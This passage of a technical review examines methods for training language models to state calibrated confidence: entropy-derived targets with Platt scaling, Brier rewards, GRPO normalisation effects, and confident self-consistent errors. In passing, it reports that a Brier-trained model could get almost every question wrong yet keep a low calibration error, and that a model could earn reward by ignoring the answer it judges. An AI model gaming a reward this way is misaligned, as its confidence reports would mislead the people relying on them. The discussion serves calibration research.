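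*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to give several answers, each with its own confidence, because a single answer with a confidence of 0.4 doesn't tell a user what the alternatives are. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested a related case with QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers, by having the model list answers and rate its confidence in each. Training on such lists reduced ECE from 0.53 to 0.08 and raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.69. A model trained only on single answers also improved on these lists, to an ECE of 0.18.

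Long answers are harder because they can be partly right. Wu and colleagues have their model write a maths solution as separate steps with a confidence for each, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful ones. They train only on whether the final answer is correct, without labels for individual steps. The gain over answering everything was 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the measure works the same way for steps as for whole answers, the model was about 1.2 times as confident in correct steps as in wrong ones. For whole answers the figure was 2.2, so locating an error within a solution is much harder than recognising that the solution is wrong.

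These experiments don't cover agents that use tools over many steps, for example to search the web or edit files. An agent would often need to state its confidence before it acts, when success still depends on what the tools return. A reward given only at the end provides little guidance about which earlier confidence estimates were wrong.

The trained models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and nearly all the questions had short answers that software, or another language model given the correct answer, could check. Training is also slow to repeat. Each run in *Rewarding Doubt* took seven days on one graphics processor. Damani and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling the test questions, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the same model again. Small differences between methods, such as that between DCPO's ECE of 0.13 and RLCR's 0.14,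 could easily disappear in a second run.

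## Training a model to state a calibrated entropy score

Most of the methods in the previous section learn from right-or-wrong labels, but a single label gives little information about how certain the model should have been. *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) illustrates this with two probability distributions over the options A to D. The model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03 in the first case, and 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 in the second. If it answers A and is right both times, the labels are the same, although the entropies are 0.43 and 1.38. Sampling several answers in each case would reveal the difference.

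Jenane and colleagues turn this spread into a training target. They sample answers to each question, compute an entropy from them and convert it into a probability of error. They then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to state that probability. After training, the model writes a short reflection and a number, without the need for repeated sampling. The number is an uncertainty, so 0.2 corresponds to a confidence of 0.8.

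### From sampled answers to an entropy

The model answers each training question several times at temperature 1.0. The prompt instructs it to give one or two sentences of reasoning and a short final answer, and to guess if it doesn't know. The score is the von Neumann entropy of the similarities between the answers' embeddings.

This score measures the spread among the embeddings of whole answers, so computing it doesn't require the model's token probabilities. It can differ widely from token entropy, because a model that reasons before answering may assign probabilities near 1 to the answer's tokens in every sample, even though the answers differ in meaning across samples.

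Jenane and colleagues base their score on the work of Walha and colleagues, who sampled ten answers at temperature 0.5 and embedded them with all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose sentence model. Jenane and colleagues don't report how many answers they sampled or which embedding model they used. Walha and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword each question, which seemed to account for much of their method's advantage in predicting errors. Jenane and colleagues don't describe this step, so their score is simpler and takes less compute, but it can't detect answers that change when the question is reworded.

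### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, converts a raw score into a probability with a logistic curve:

target uncertainty = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(A × entropy + B)))

A sets how fast uncertainty rises with entropy, and B sets the uncertainty at an entropy of 0. To fit them, Jenane and colleagues use held-out questions with known answers. The model answers each one at temperature 0.1, and GPT-4o-mini labels the answer correct or incorrect. They then choose the A and B that give the lowest logarithmic penalty on these labels.

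They don't publish their fitted values, so the table uses hypothetical ones, A = 4 and B = −2.5, for the earlier example in which three of four samples agree and the fourth differs to some degree.

| Similarity of the fourth answer to the others | Entropy | Target uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.562 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.158 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 |

In the first row, 4 × 0.562 − 2.5 is about −0.25, and the logistic curve turns this into 0.44. The last row applies whenever all the samples agree, even on a wrong answer. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every sample gets a target of 0.08.

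That target is still right on average if 8% of the unanimous answers are wrong. Platt scaling can allow for consistent errors as a group, but it can't identify individual ones. If A is positive, the scaling also leaves the order of the questions unchanged, so it can't improve the score's AUROC.

The best value of B makes the average target equal to the share of wrong answers among the held-out questions. This is because the derivative of the logarithmic penalty with respect to B is the sum of the differences between each question's target and its outcome (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right), and this sum is zero at the best B. This guarantee covers only questions like those used for the fit. On maths problems, the same entropy may correspond to a different error rate.

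How well the curve fits also depends on how the raw scores are distributed. *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (2024) reports that standard Platt scaling works poorly on language models' token probabilities because these cluster tightly near 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 imply odds of 99 and 999, but they differ by only 0.009, so a smooth curve treats them almost alike. The paper spreads out the cluster before fitting the curve. Entropy scores may cluster similarly at 0, but no transformation can give different targets to two questions that both have an entropy of exactly 0.

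### Rewarding a number close to the target

For the reinforcement learning stage, the model receives a question together with an answer it wrote earlier. It reflects in one or two sentences on why the answer might be right or wrong, then states a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

reward = 1 − max(0.05, |stated uncertainty − target|)

Any number within 0.05 of the target earns the maximum reward of 0.95. With a target of 0.44, stating 0.40 earns 0.95 and stating 0.10 earns 0.66.

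Jenane and colleagues compare this with a Brier reward, which uses the right-or-wrong label:

Brier reward = 1 − (stated uncertainty − outcome)²

Here the outcome is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The table shows both rewards, with the Brier average calculated for answers that have a 44% chance of being wrong.

| Stated uncertainty | Entropy reward | Brier reward if right | Brier reward if wrong | Average Brier reward |
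|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Both rewards favour 0.40 on average, but only the entropy reward favours it every time on this question. The Brier reward favours 0.10 whenever the answer happens to be right, so the model has to see many similar questions to learn that 0.40 is better on average.

As in *Rewarding Doubt*, the answer is fixed, so the model can't raise its reward by answering wrongly on purpose. A model that did so could still have a low ECE. In one test by Tan and colleagues, the model trained on the Brier penalty alone got almost every question wrong but had an ECE of 0.009.

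Training changes only a small set of added weights, using a technique called Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Jenane and colleagues use rank 16. At that rank, the thin matrices for a 4,000 × 4,000 weight matrix contain 2 × 16 × 4,000 = 128,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in the original. Software can switch the added weights off while the model answers and on when it judges its answer, and in that case the training can't change the model's accuracy.

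### Results on trivia and maths

Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and tested it on 2,000 others. They used GRPO for 1,000 updates, sampling 16 reflections per question at temperature 1.5. Each training run took 10 to 14 hours on one H200 GPU. They also tested the models on GSM8K maths problems, without further training or refitting.

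The base model appears twice in the table. In the first row it stated only a number, and in the second it reflected first, using the same prompt as the trained models. Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated. Here it compares the stated uncertainties with the Platt-scaled entropies.

| Method | Trivia ECE | Trivia AUROC | Trivia Spearman | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC |
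|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.03 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Base model with reflection | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.17 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.52 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy reward | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.67 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

A brief reflection raised the base model's AUROC on trivia from 0.519 to 0.662 without any training. Training with either reward raised it much further. ECE with the entropy reward was less than half that with the Brier reward on trivia, and about a tenth on GSM8K. The Brier reward gave a slightly higher AUROC on both. With 2,000 test questions, each AUROC on trivia has a margin of error of roughly 0.02, so the models trained with the two rewards may rank answers equally well.

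The entropy reward therefore improved the scale of the numbers, but there is no sign that it improved their order. Jenane and colleagues describe it as superior to the Brier reward on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, but this is true only of calibration. Their Brier baseline differs from RLCR, which trains the answer along with the confidence, so the comparison doesn't show how RLCR would have performed.

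The entropy reward needs fewer graded answers than the Brier reward, an advantage the table doesn't show. The Brier reward needs a graded answer for every training question, while the entropy reward needs them only to fit A and B, two numbers that can be estimated from a small set. That would be useful in fields where questions are plentiful but expert grading is expensive.

### Gaps in the comparison

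The Spearman correlations give little evidence about whether the entropy reward is better, because the model trained with that reward learned to match the same target used for comparison. Its correlation of 0.67 shows that it learned the target fairly well. The Brier model reached 0.52 without being trained on the target, presumably because the model tends to get questions with widely spread answers wrong.

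The table also has no row for the sampled entropy itself, so we can't tell how much ranking accuracy the model loses by stating the score instead of computing it. The closest published figures come from Walha and colleagues, who tested predictive kernel entropy, a score based on the embeddings of ten answers to the original question. For Phi-4, its AUROC was 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.78 on Natural Questions. For Llama 4 Maverick, it was 0.74 and 0.71. The trained model's 0.815 is in the same range, but the models, sampling temperatures and test questions differ. The sampled entropy might also be well calibrated on trivia after Platt scaling, in which case the main benefit of training would be speed.

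Another weakness is that the target depends only on the question. Suppose three of four samples name one city and the fourth names another. The entropy is 0.562 and the target is 0.44, whichever city the model is judging. The model could therefore earn the full reward by ignoring the answer and judging only how hard the question looks. The majority answer is probably more likely to be right, and a target based on each answer's share of the samples would reflect this. The problem may rarely arise in these tests, because answers generated at temperature 0.1 usually match the majority. It would matter more if the model were asked to judge an unusual answer or one from another source.

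Training on this target can also penalise justified doubt. Suppose that every sample names Sydney, so the target is 0.08, but during its reflection the model recalls something about Canberra and states an uncertainty of 0.7. It earns an entropy reward of 0.38, compared with 0.95 for stating 0.08, whereas the Brier reward would be 0.91 for stating 0.7 and 0.15 for stating 0.08. Bereket and Leskovec raise a similar objection to training on estimated probabilities in general, which requires good estimates beforehand and gives the model less opportunity to learn to make more precise ones.

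The ECE of 0.032 on GSM8K is the most surprising result and the hardest to interpret. In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, a model gets 35 wrong, 10 of them among the 50 problems that look easy to it and 25 among the 50 that look hard. The table compares two models that distinguish these two groups equally well.

| Stated uncertainty | ECE with bins of width 0.1 | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
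| 0.20 on easy, 0.50 on hard | 0 | 0.66 | 0.205 |
| 0.34 on easy, 0.36 on hard | 0 | 0.66 | 0.225 |

The numbers in the first row match the error rate in each group. In the second row, the model states nearly the same uncertainty for every problem. The ECE is also 0 there, because all the stated values fall into one bin whose average, 0.35, happens to equal the overall error rate. Both rows have about the AUROC that Jenane and colleagues report for GSM8K. A reliability diagram or a Brier score would help distinguish the two cases, but Jenane and colleagues publish neither.

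Some evidence suggests the second case. If the base model was overconfident throughout, its error rate was at least as high as its ECE, so it got at least 42% of the trivia questions and 32% of the maths problems wrong. In tests by Prabhudesai and colleagues, the same model solved 78% of GSM8K before training. The instruction to reason in only one or two sentences probably caused the extra errors. It would also have brought the maths error rate closer to the trivia error rate, so a model that simply carried over its usual level of uncertainty from trivia could look well calibrated in maths.

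The Brier model ranked the maths answers just as well but had an ECE of 0.333. The table doesn't show whether its confidence scores were too high or too low. A Platt curve fitted to a modest number of graded maths answers could probably correct most of the miscalibration.

All the results come from a single model, and the table includes no margins of error or results from repeated training runs. Jenane and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test more models.

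### Whether the Brier baseline was handicapped

The entropy reward uses absolute error, which encourages false certainty when the target is a right-or-wrong label. A graded target avoids this problem as long as the model can accurately predict the target for each question. For example, if the target is 0.44, the model earns the most reward by stating a number near 0.44.

A milder version of the problem occurs when the model can't distinguish between questions with different targets. Suppose three such questions have targets of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.44. To be calibrated, the model should state their average, 0.20. But the average absolute error is smallest at the median, 0.08, and the tolerance of 0.05 raises the score that earns the most reward only to 0.13. The entropy reward therefore leads to some overconfidence when most of these questions have low targets and a few have high ones. Using squared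 distance from the target would avoid this, because the average minimises it. The tolerance can also add to the error, since a model that is off by 0.05 on every question still earns the maximum reward.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may be the more serious issue for the Brier baseline. Jenane and colleagues describe GRPO as using group-normalised rewards and don't mention leaving out the division. All 16 reflections in a group concern the same fixed answer, so they share one label. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, the division pushed forecasts to the extremes under this condition. It may have done the same to the Brier baseline, but this is an inference that Jenane and colleagues don't test.

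The division can turn a Brier reward into something close to an absolute-error reward on a right-or-wrong label. When this happens, the model's stated score drifts towards 0 on any type of question it gets right more than half the time.

The entropy reward avoids this distortion because it uses absolute error, whose slope has the same size above and below the target. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore changes the size of the updates but not the balance between upward and downward updates.

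*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training models to forecast events, proves that the division leaves the best forecast unchanged only if the spread of rewards within a group is the same for every possible outcome. Otherwise the division shifts the forecast, though not always towards overconfidence. Under Bereket and Leskovec's approximation, for example, if an event has a 60% chance and the spread is twice as large when it doesn't happen, the best forecast moves from 0.6 to 0.75. If the spread is instead twice as large when the event happens, the best forecast moves to about 0.43. *AlphaBet* leaves the division out.

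It is unclear from Jenane and colleagues' results whether this happened. An ECE of 0.157 on trivia is consistent with some drift to the extremes. But in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments the drift also made the ranking worse, whereas Jenane and colleagues' Brier model had the highest AUROC in the table. Sampling at temperature 1.5 may have kept the statements in each group far enough apart to limit the bias, or 1,000 updates may have been too few for it to develop fully. Clipping is unlikely to explain the poor calibration, because when Bereket and Leskovec varied the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.001, the calibration of all the algorithms barely changed.

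Bani-Harouni and colleagues used PPO, so they had no such division, but their results are also ambiguous. Their Llama-3-8B model became well calibrated, while their Qwen-2.5-3B model had about the same ECE as the Brier baseline here. Qwen models may be harder to calibrate this way.

In the published comparison, only the entropy method has the benefit of a fitted curve. Two small checks would help. One is to retrain the Brier baseline without the division. The other is to apply Platt scaling to the Brier model's stated confidence, using the same held-out labels that the entropy method uses for its targets. The scaling would leave the Brier model's AUROC at 0.834 and would probably remove much of its calibration error on trivia.

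### Other training on agreement among samples

Graded targets predate this pipeline. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 in 2022 to add a probability to each answer, using the model's accuracy on a group of similar questions as the target. That target reflects correctness directly, but it is the same for every question in a group.

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) used a method close to that of Jenane and colleagues, but with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They sampled 100 answers to each question, calculated each distinct answer's share of the samples, and converted the shares into probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a step-shaped curve that never falls as the share rises. Isotonic regression can fit shapes that a logistic curve can't, but it needs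 more graded answers. They used 20,000 questions. They then sorted the probabilities into five equal ranges, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tuned the model to write the matching phrase after its answer.

Because each answer has its own share, a common answer and a rare answer to the same question get different targets. Hager and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and SocialIQA (social situations). They compared it with prompting the original model for its confidence and with grouping 20 sampled answers by meaning.

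| Questions and model | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, 20 samples | AUROC, trained | Correct, prompted (%) | Correct, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Ministral-8B | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 63.7 | 60.1 |
| MMLU, Llama-3B | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 | 61.3 | 53.2 |
| SocialIQA, Ministral-8B | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| SocialIQA, Llama-3B | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 | 68.5 | 65.3 |

The trained models ranked their answers better with one response than the sampling method did with 20, likely in part because training averages out the random variation in individual samples. A model that learns from sampled answers can therefore do better than a sampling-based score, which is relevant to the row missing from Jenane and colleagues' table. Correctness also entered the training data in a second way, because Hager and colleagues always included correct answers but limited the number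 of incorrect ones.

Accuracy fell after training in every row, by up to 8 percentage points. This fine-tuning also changed how the model answers. Hager and colleagues note that including more incorrect answers may improve the stated confidence but reduce accuracy. Jenane and colleagues avoid this trade-off by holding the answer fixed.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler target. The model answers each question ten times at temperature 1, GPT-4.1 groups the answers by meaning, and the model learns to state the share of the most common answer as its confidence. This requires no graded answers. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that in post-trained models these shares are often higher than the model's accuracy, so a model that learned to state them perfectly would be overconfident.

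Shi and colleagues come closest to an independent test of von Neumann entropy as a training target. They argue that general-purpose embeddings hide important differences between answers. For example, A and B have similar embeddings, as do 52 and 53, although at most one answer in each pair can be correct. Their target, also called SAGE, multiplies the similarity of two responses by 0.8 if their final answers differ. Suppose three of four samples say 52, the fourth says 53, and the embeddings give a similarity of 0.9 between the two answers. The multiplication lowers that similarity to 0.72, which raises the entropy from 0.158 to 0.326. They then divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which gives 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

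They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 20 sampled answers per question. In training, statements closer to the target get more weight, and only the words that express uncertainty affect the loss. They compared SAGE with three other targets, including a von Neumann entropy based on embeddings alone. The table shows the share of correct answers in the smallest high-confidence subset they report. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

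| Training target | MATH500 (%) | TriviaQA (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer | 70 | 54 | 24 |
| Semantic entropy | 72 | 54 | 18 |
| Von Neumann entropy of embeddings | 72 | 52 | 18 |
| SAGE | 74 | 65 | 57 |

The differences on MATH500 are too small to matter with 100 test questions. SAGE has a clear lead on TriviaQA. The gap on MMLU-Pro fits the argument about answer letters, but it is suspiciously large, because Shi and colleagues say they judged all the methods on the same pool of answers. In their largest subset, which seems to contain 80% of the answers, 41% were correct with SAGE and 16% with the entropy of embeddings. If both figures came from the same pool, the remaining 20% of answers would have to be almost all wrong with SAGE and almost all right with the entropy of embeddings.

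SAGE also has very low calibration errors, such as an ECE of 0.024 on MATH500, but these appear to measure agreement with the sampled target instead of correctness. In one variant, the model always stated an uncertainty of 0. Its ECE would have equalled its error rate, probably around 0.4, if it had been measured against correctness. The published ECE is 0.178, close to the average target of 0.193. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they align stated uncertainty with the model's own behaviour, and that a model can be stable but wrong. SAGE has no step like Platt scaling to convert its scores into probabilities of error, so a stated uncertainty of 0.24 doesn't mean that 24% of such answers are wrong.

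The Platt step is therefore important, even though it has only two parameters. It is the only part of Jenane and colleagues' training that uses the correctness of answers, and without it their model would learn to report only how much its answers vary.

Agreement among samples can also be used to change how often a model gives each answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does this with CSR, a method whose reward combines each response's correctness with its agreement with the other responses. CSR doesn't train the model to state its confidence, so a user would again need to sample several answers to obtain it. The paper notes that two other methods, FUT and RLMF, use agreement to train a stated confidence or cautious wording and leave the distribution of answers largely unchanged.

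## What trained confidence tracks on unfamiliar questions

SAGE deliberately trains a model to report how much its answers vary. Training on correctness should teach a model to recognize when it is wrong, which is more useful. But a model could do well in that training just by reporting how consistent its answers are, because consistent answers are usually correct. The two skills lead to different confidence reports only on questions where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined which of the two skills models learn.

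### Ten models predicting their own accuracy

Yax and colleagues used ten open models, nearly all with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and three sources of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro for academic subjects, MedMCQA for medicine, and generated arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each had a version with 4 options and one with 10, which made five datasets. They excluded whole topics from training and used them only for testing, such as ophthalmology, physiology and skin in the medical questions.

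The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the probabilities of the option letters fully describe a model's answer. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measures how strongly the probabilities concentrate on one option:

output consistency = 1 − (entropy over the options ÷ log of the number of options)

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Correct option | Accuracy | Output consistency |
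|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | B | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 each | any | 0.25 | 0 |

In the second row, the model is consistently wrong. Confidence that tracks accuracy would be close to 0 there, while confidence that tracks consistency would be as high as in the first row.

Yax and colleagues trained a model to read a question with its options and predict its own accuracy before answering. The prediction came from a linear probe on the last layer, which they trained together with a set of LoRA weights to minimise the squared error. The target accuracies came from the original model, so training couldn't change the answers.

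Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the test topics, averaged over models and datasets. Some of this improvement may come from replacing a written number with a probe, but an untrained probe gives arbitrary outputs, so there was no cleaner baseline.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

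The results for Qwen3.5-9B, tested on the four-option versions, show two different patterns.

| Test questions | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, confidence was about right when the model usually chose the correct option, but far too high on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong one. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's accuracy was often lower. To predict a lower accuracy, the model would have to detect that its preferred option was probably wrong.

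Confidence can be well calibrated even if it correlates more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. Suppose a model answers 200 questions with four options each. In 100 of them it puts a probability of 0.97 on one option, which is correct 80 times, and in the other 100 it spreads its probability evenly. If nothing separates the wrong firm answers from the right ones, the best prediction for all 100 firm answers is 0.78, the model's average chance of sampling the correct option, and the best prediction for the rest is 0.25. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, but their correlation is 1 with consistency and only about 0.70 with accuracy. The medical results therefore show that the model often failed to detect individual errors, which is compatible with good calibration. Yax and colleagues mainly report correlations, which don't depend on the scale of the confidence scores, so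 calibration on new topics remains unclear.

They then tested every trained model on all five datasets. The table gives the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a negative number means confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
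| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The arithmetic models' confidence tracked accuracy only on arithmetic. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the arithmetic test and training questions. The test questions were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training questions included multiplications by longer numbers. Philosophy questions are not as similar to any of the MMLU-Pro training topics.

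To check this explanation on individual questions, they used an embedding model to measure each test question's average distance from the 100 nearest training questions. On more distant questions, confidence tended to be closer to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the correlation between confidence and consistency levelled off early in training. With more training, confidence came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on the test topics it continued to follow consistency. In later training, the model therefore seems to have memorised how well it does on particular questions. A developer who tested on questions from the training topics could easily mistake this for a general ability to detect errors.

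The arithmetic result may have another cause. The adapted model saw the options and trained on 108,000 problems, so it might have learned to work out the correct option itself and judge whether the original model would choose it. Its confidence would then also track accuracy on similar problems. Yax and colleagues don't test this possibility.

They tested whether the probe simply reads consistency from the last layer, which directly determines the option probabilities. When they moved the probe to the middle of the network and retrained, confidence on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA followed consistency as much as before. On arithmetic, the advantage of accuracy over consistency almost disappeared, falling from 0.27 to 0.02. The probe's position therefore does not explain why confidence follows consistency.

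### A return to entropy

Output consistency falls linearly as the entropy over the answer options rises, so a correlation of 0.94 with consistency is a correlation of −0.94 with that entropy. Each answer is a single letter, so wording doesn't vary and this entropy is also the semantic entropy. A model trained only on correctness may therefore rely on an entropy-like signal for questions unlike those it trained on.

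This might help explain why the entropy reward of Jenane and colleagues transferred well from trivia to maths. If the entropy-like part of confidence is the part that transfers, training on entropy directly would teach the model that part and nothing specific to trivia. Consistent with this, Kossen and colleagues found that probes for semantic entropy transferred better than probes for correctness, and that activations predicted semantic entropy more accurately than they predicted correctness.

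But this is only a hypothesis, and it explains just half of the result. If the model trained with the Brier reward also fell back on an entropy-like signal, that would explain why the two models ranked maths answers about equally well. It wouldn't explain the entropy model's lower ECE, because the same consistency score can correspond to very different accuracies. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* gives an example in which questions where 8 of 10 samples agree have an accuracy of only 0.35. The paper therefore also uses a training target that replaces each consistency score with the accuracy measured at that score.

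*BaseCal* (2026) found that temperature scaling, another way to rescale confidence using graded answers, failed on new datasets where the model's accuracy was different. A method trained on questions without correctness labels held up better. Jenane and colleagues' method should have the same weakness as temperature scaling, because they fitted their Platt curve to graded trivia answers, even though the *BaseCal* result seems to favour entropy targets. Measuring how closely the Brier model's stated uncertainty follows entropy on the maths questions could test the hypothesis, but Jenane and colleagues published that comparison only for trivia.

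### When every sample has the same error

The hardest errors to detect are those a model repeats in every sample, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. Yax and colleagues point out that training texts contain errors, so a model can assign as much confidence to a false claim as to a true one. They suggest such errors may be impossible to detect using only the model itself.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that when a model's answers have the same meaning in every sample, they are wrong nearly half the time on some datasets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for supervised probes.

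Post-training seems to make the problem worse. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models gave such answers to 0.2–0.5% of the questions and the post-trained models to 2.5–9.3%. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but with identical prompts, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced such an error, the model repeated its wrong answer all ten times in 68.4% of cases.

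Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all agree with it. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly as model size increased, while other errors became much rarer.

They also tested how well different scores separate self-consistent errors from correct answers. The table shows each score's AUROC, averaged over four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ. "Other dataset" means they trained the probe on one of these datasets and tested it on the other.

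| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe, other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe plus a second model, other dataset | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probe plus a second model, same dataset | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from how these errors are defined, so the probe results are more informative. The probes scored 0.75 even on the other dataset, and they can't be relying on consistency, because the errors are at least as consistent as the correct answers. The model therefore contains some information about these errors that carries over between fairly similar kinds of question. This is better than the results of Yax and colleagues would suggest. But Tan, Sun and colleagues trained these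 probes specifically on self-consistent errors, and a detector trained on a normal mixture might learn to rely on consistency instead.

How well an error can be detected from a model's internal states may depend on what caused the error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compare two kinds of wrong answer. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person may guess a birthplace. A model may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name often appears with that city in its training data. To separate the two, they blocked the model from using the subject's name when producing the answer. If this changed the answer's probabilities a lot, they counted the error as based on an association.

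With Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.93 for the guesses but only 0.69 for the association errors. The answer's probability had an AUROC of 0.86 for the guesses and 0.49 for the association errors. Similarly, when trained to decline, the model learned to decline 82% of the questions on which it would guess but only 33% of those with association errors, even though it had trained on the same kind of question in each case.

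Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, and that recalling a false association looks much like recalling a fact. Errors from false associations made up about 29% of the wrong answers for the most popular subjects and about 1% for the least popular.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy on questions where the model has the correct knowledge, so some confident errors don't come from false beliefs. Rewording the question might draw out the right answer in these cases, but it wouldn't help with a false belief that persists under every wording.

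### What can expose a consistent error

*Position* (2026) notes that a model can't compute its own accuracy without an outside source of truth, such as graded answers from the same domain, another model or retrieved documents.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether an answer was correct and combined it with entropy scores to decide when a model should abstain. On TriviaQA, many of Qwen3-4B's answers had a semantic entropy of 0, including both right and wrong ones. The probe gave these answers different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

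| Model on TriviaQA | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither entropy nor the probe was better for every model, but combining them generally improved on entropy alone. The benefit was clearest when the system had to keep its error rate low. On biomedical questions, entropy scores alone couldn't bring Ministral's error rate below 15% unless the system declined almost everything, and adding the probe lowered that limit. The main exception was MedicalQA, the hardest of the three datasets, where adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably help the system meet its target error rate. So graded answers are less useful on subjects a model has learned little about, which may be where users most need a warning.

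A second model helps because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan, Sun and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and averaged the two probes' scores. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.813 by itself, but combining the two gave 0.845. With Llama-3.1-70B, the second probe reached 0.874 by itself and the combination reached 0.879.

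The small model must have contributed different information, since it was no better by itself. The large model probably helped mostly by knowing more, in which case a user might do better to ask it directly. The two models are also more likely to share misconceptions that are common in training texts.

Retrieving documents is the most direct remedy, because a page that names Canberra as Australia's capital doesn't depend on what the model learned in training. But a system that looks something up only when confidence is low will never check a confident error. In the retrieval experiment of Xie and colleagues, which used a familiar task, leaving the 42% most confident answers unchecked lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Doing the same on unfamiliar questions could lower it more, because confidence predicts accuracy less well there.

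Methods that only prompt or resample the same model seem to help little. Huang and colleagues tried five techniques that are applied when the model answers, including a cautious prompt, self-correction and an entropy threshold. None removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

### Transfer in larger models

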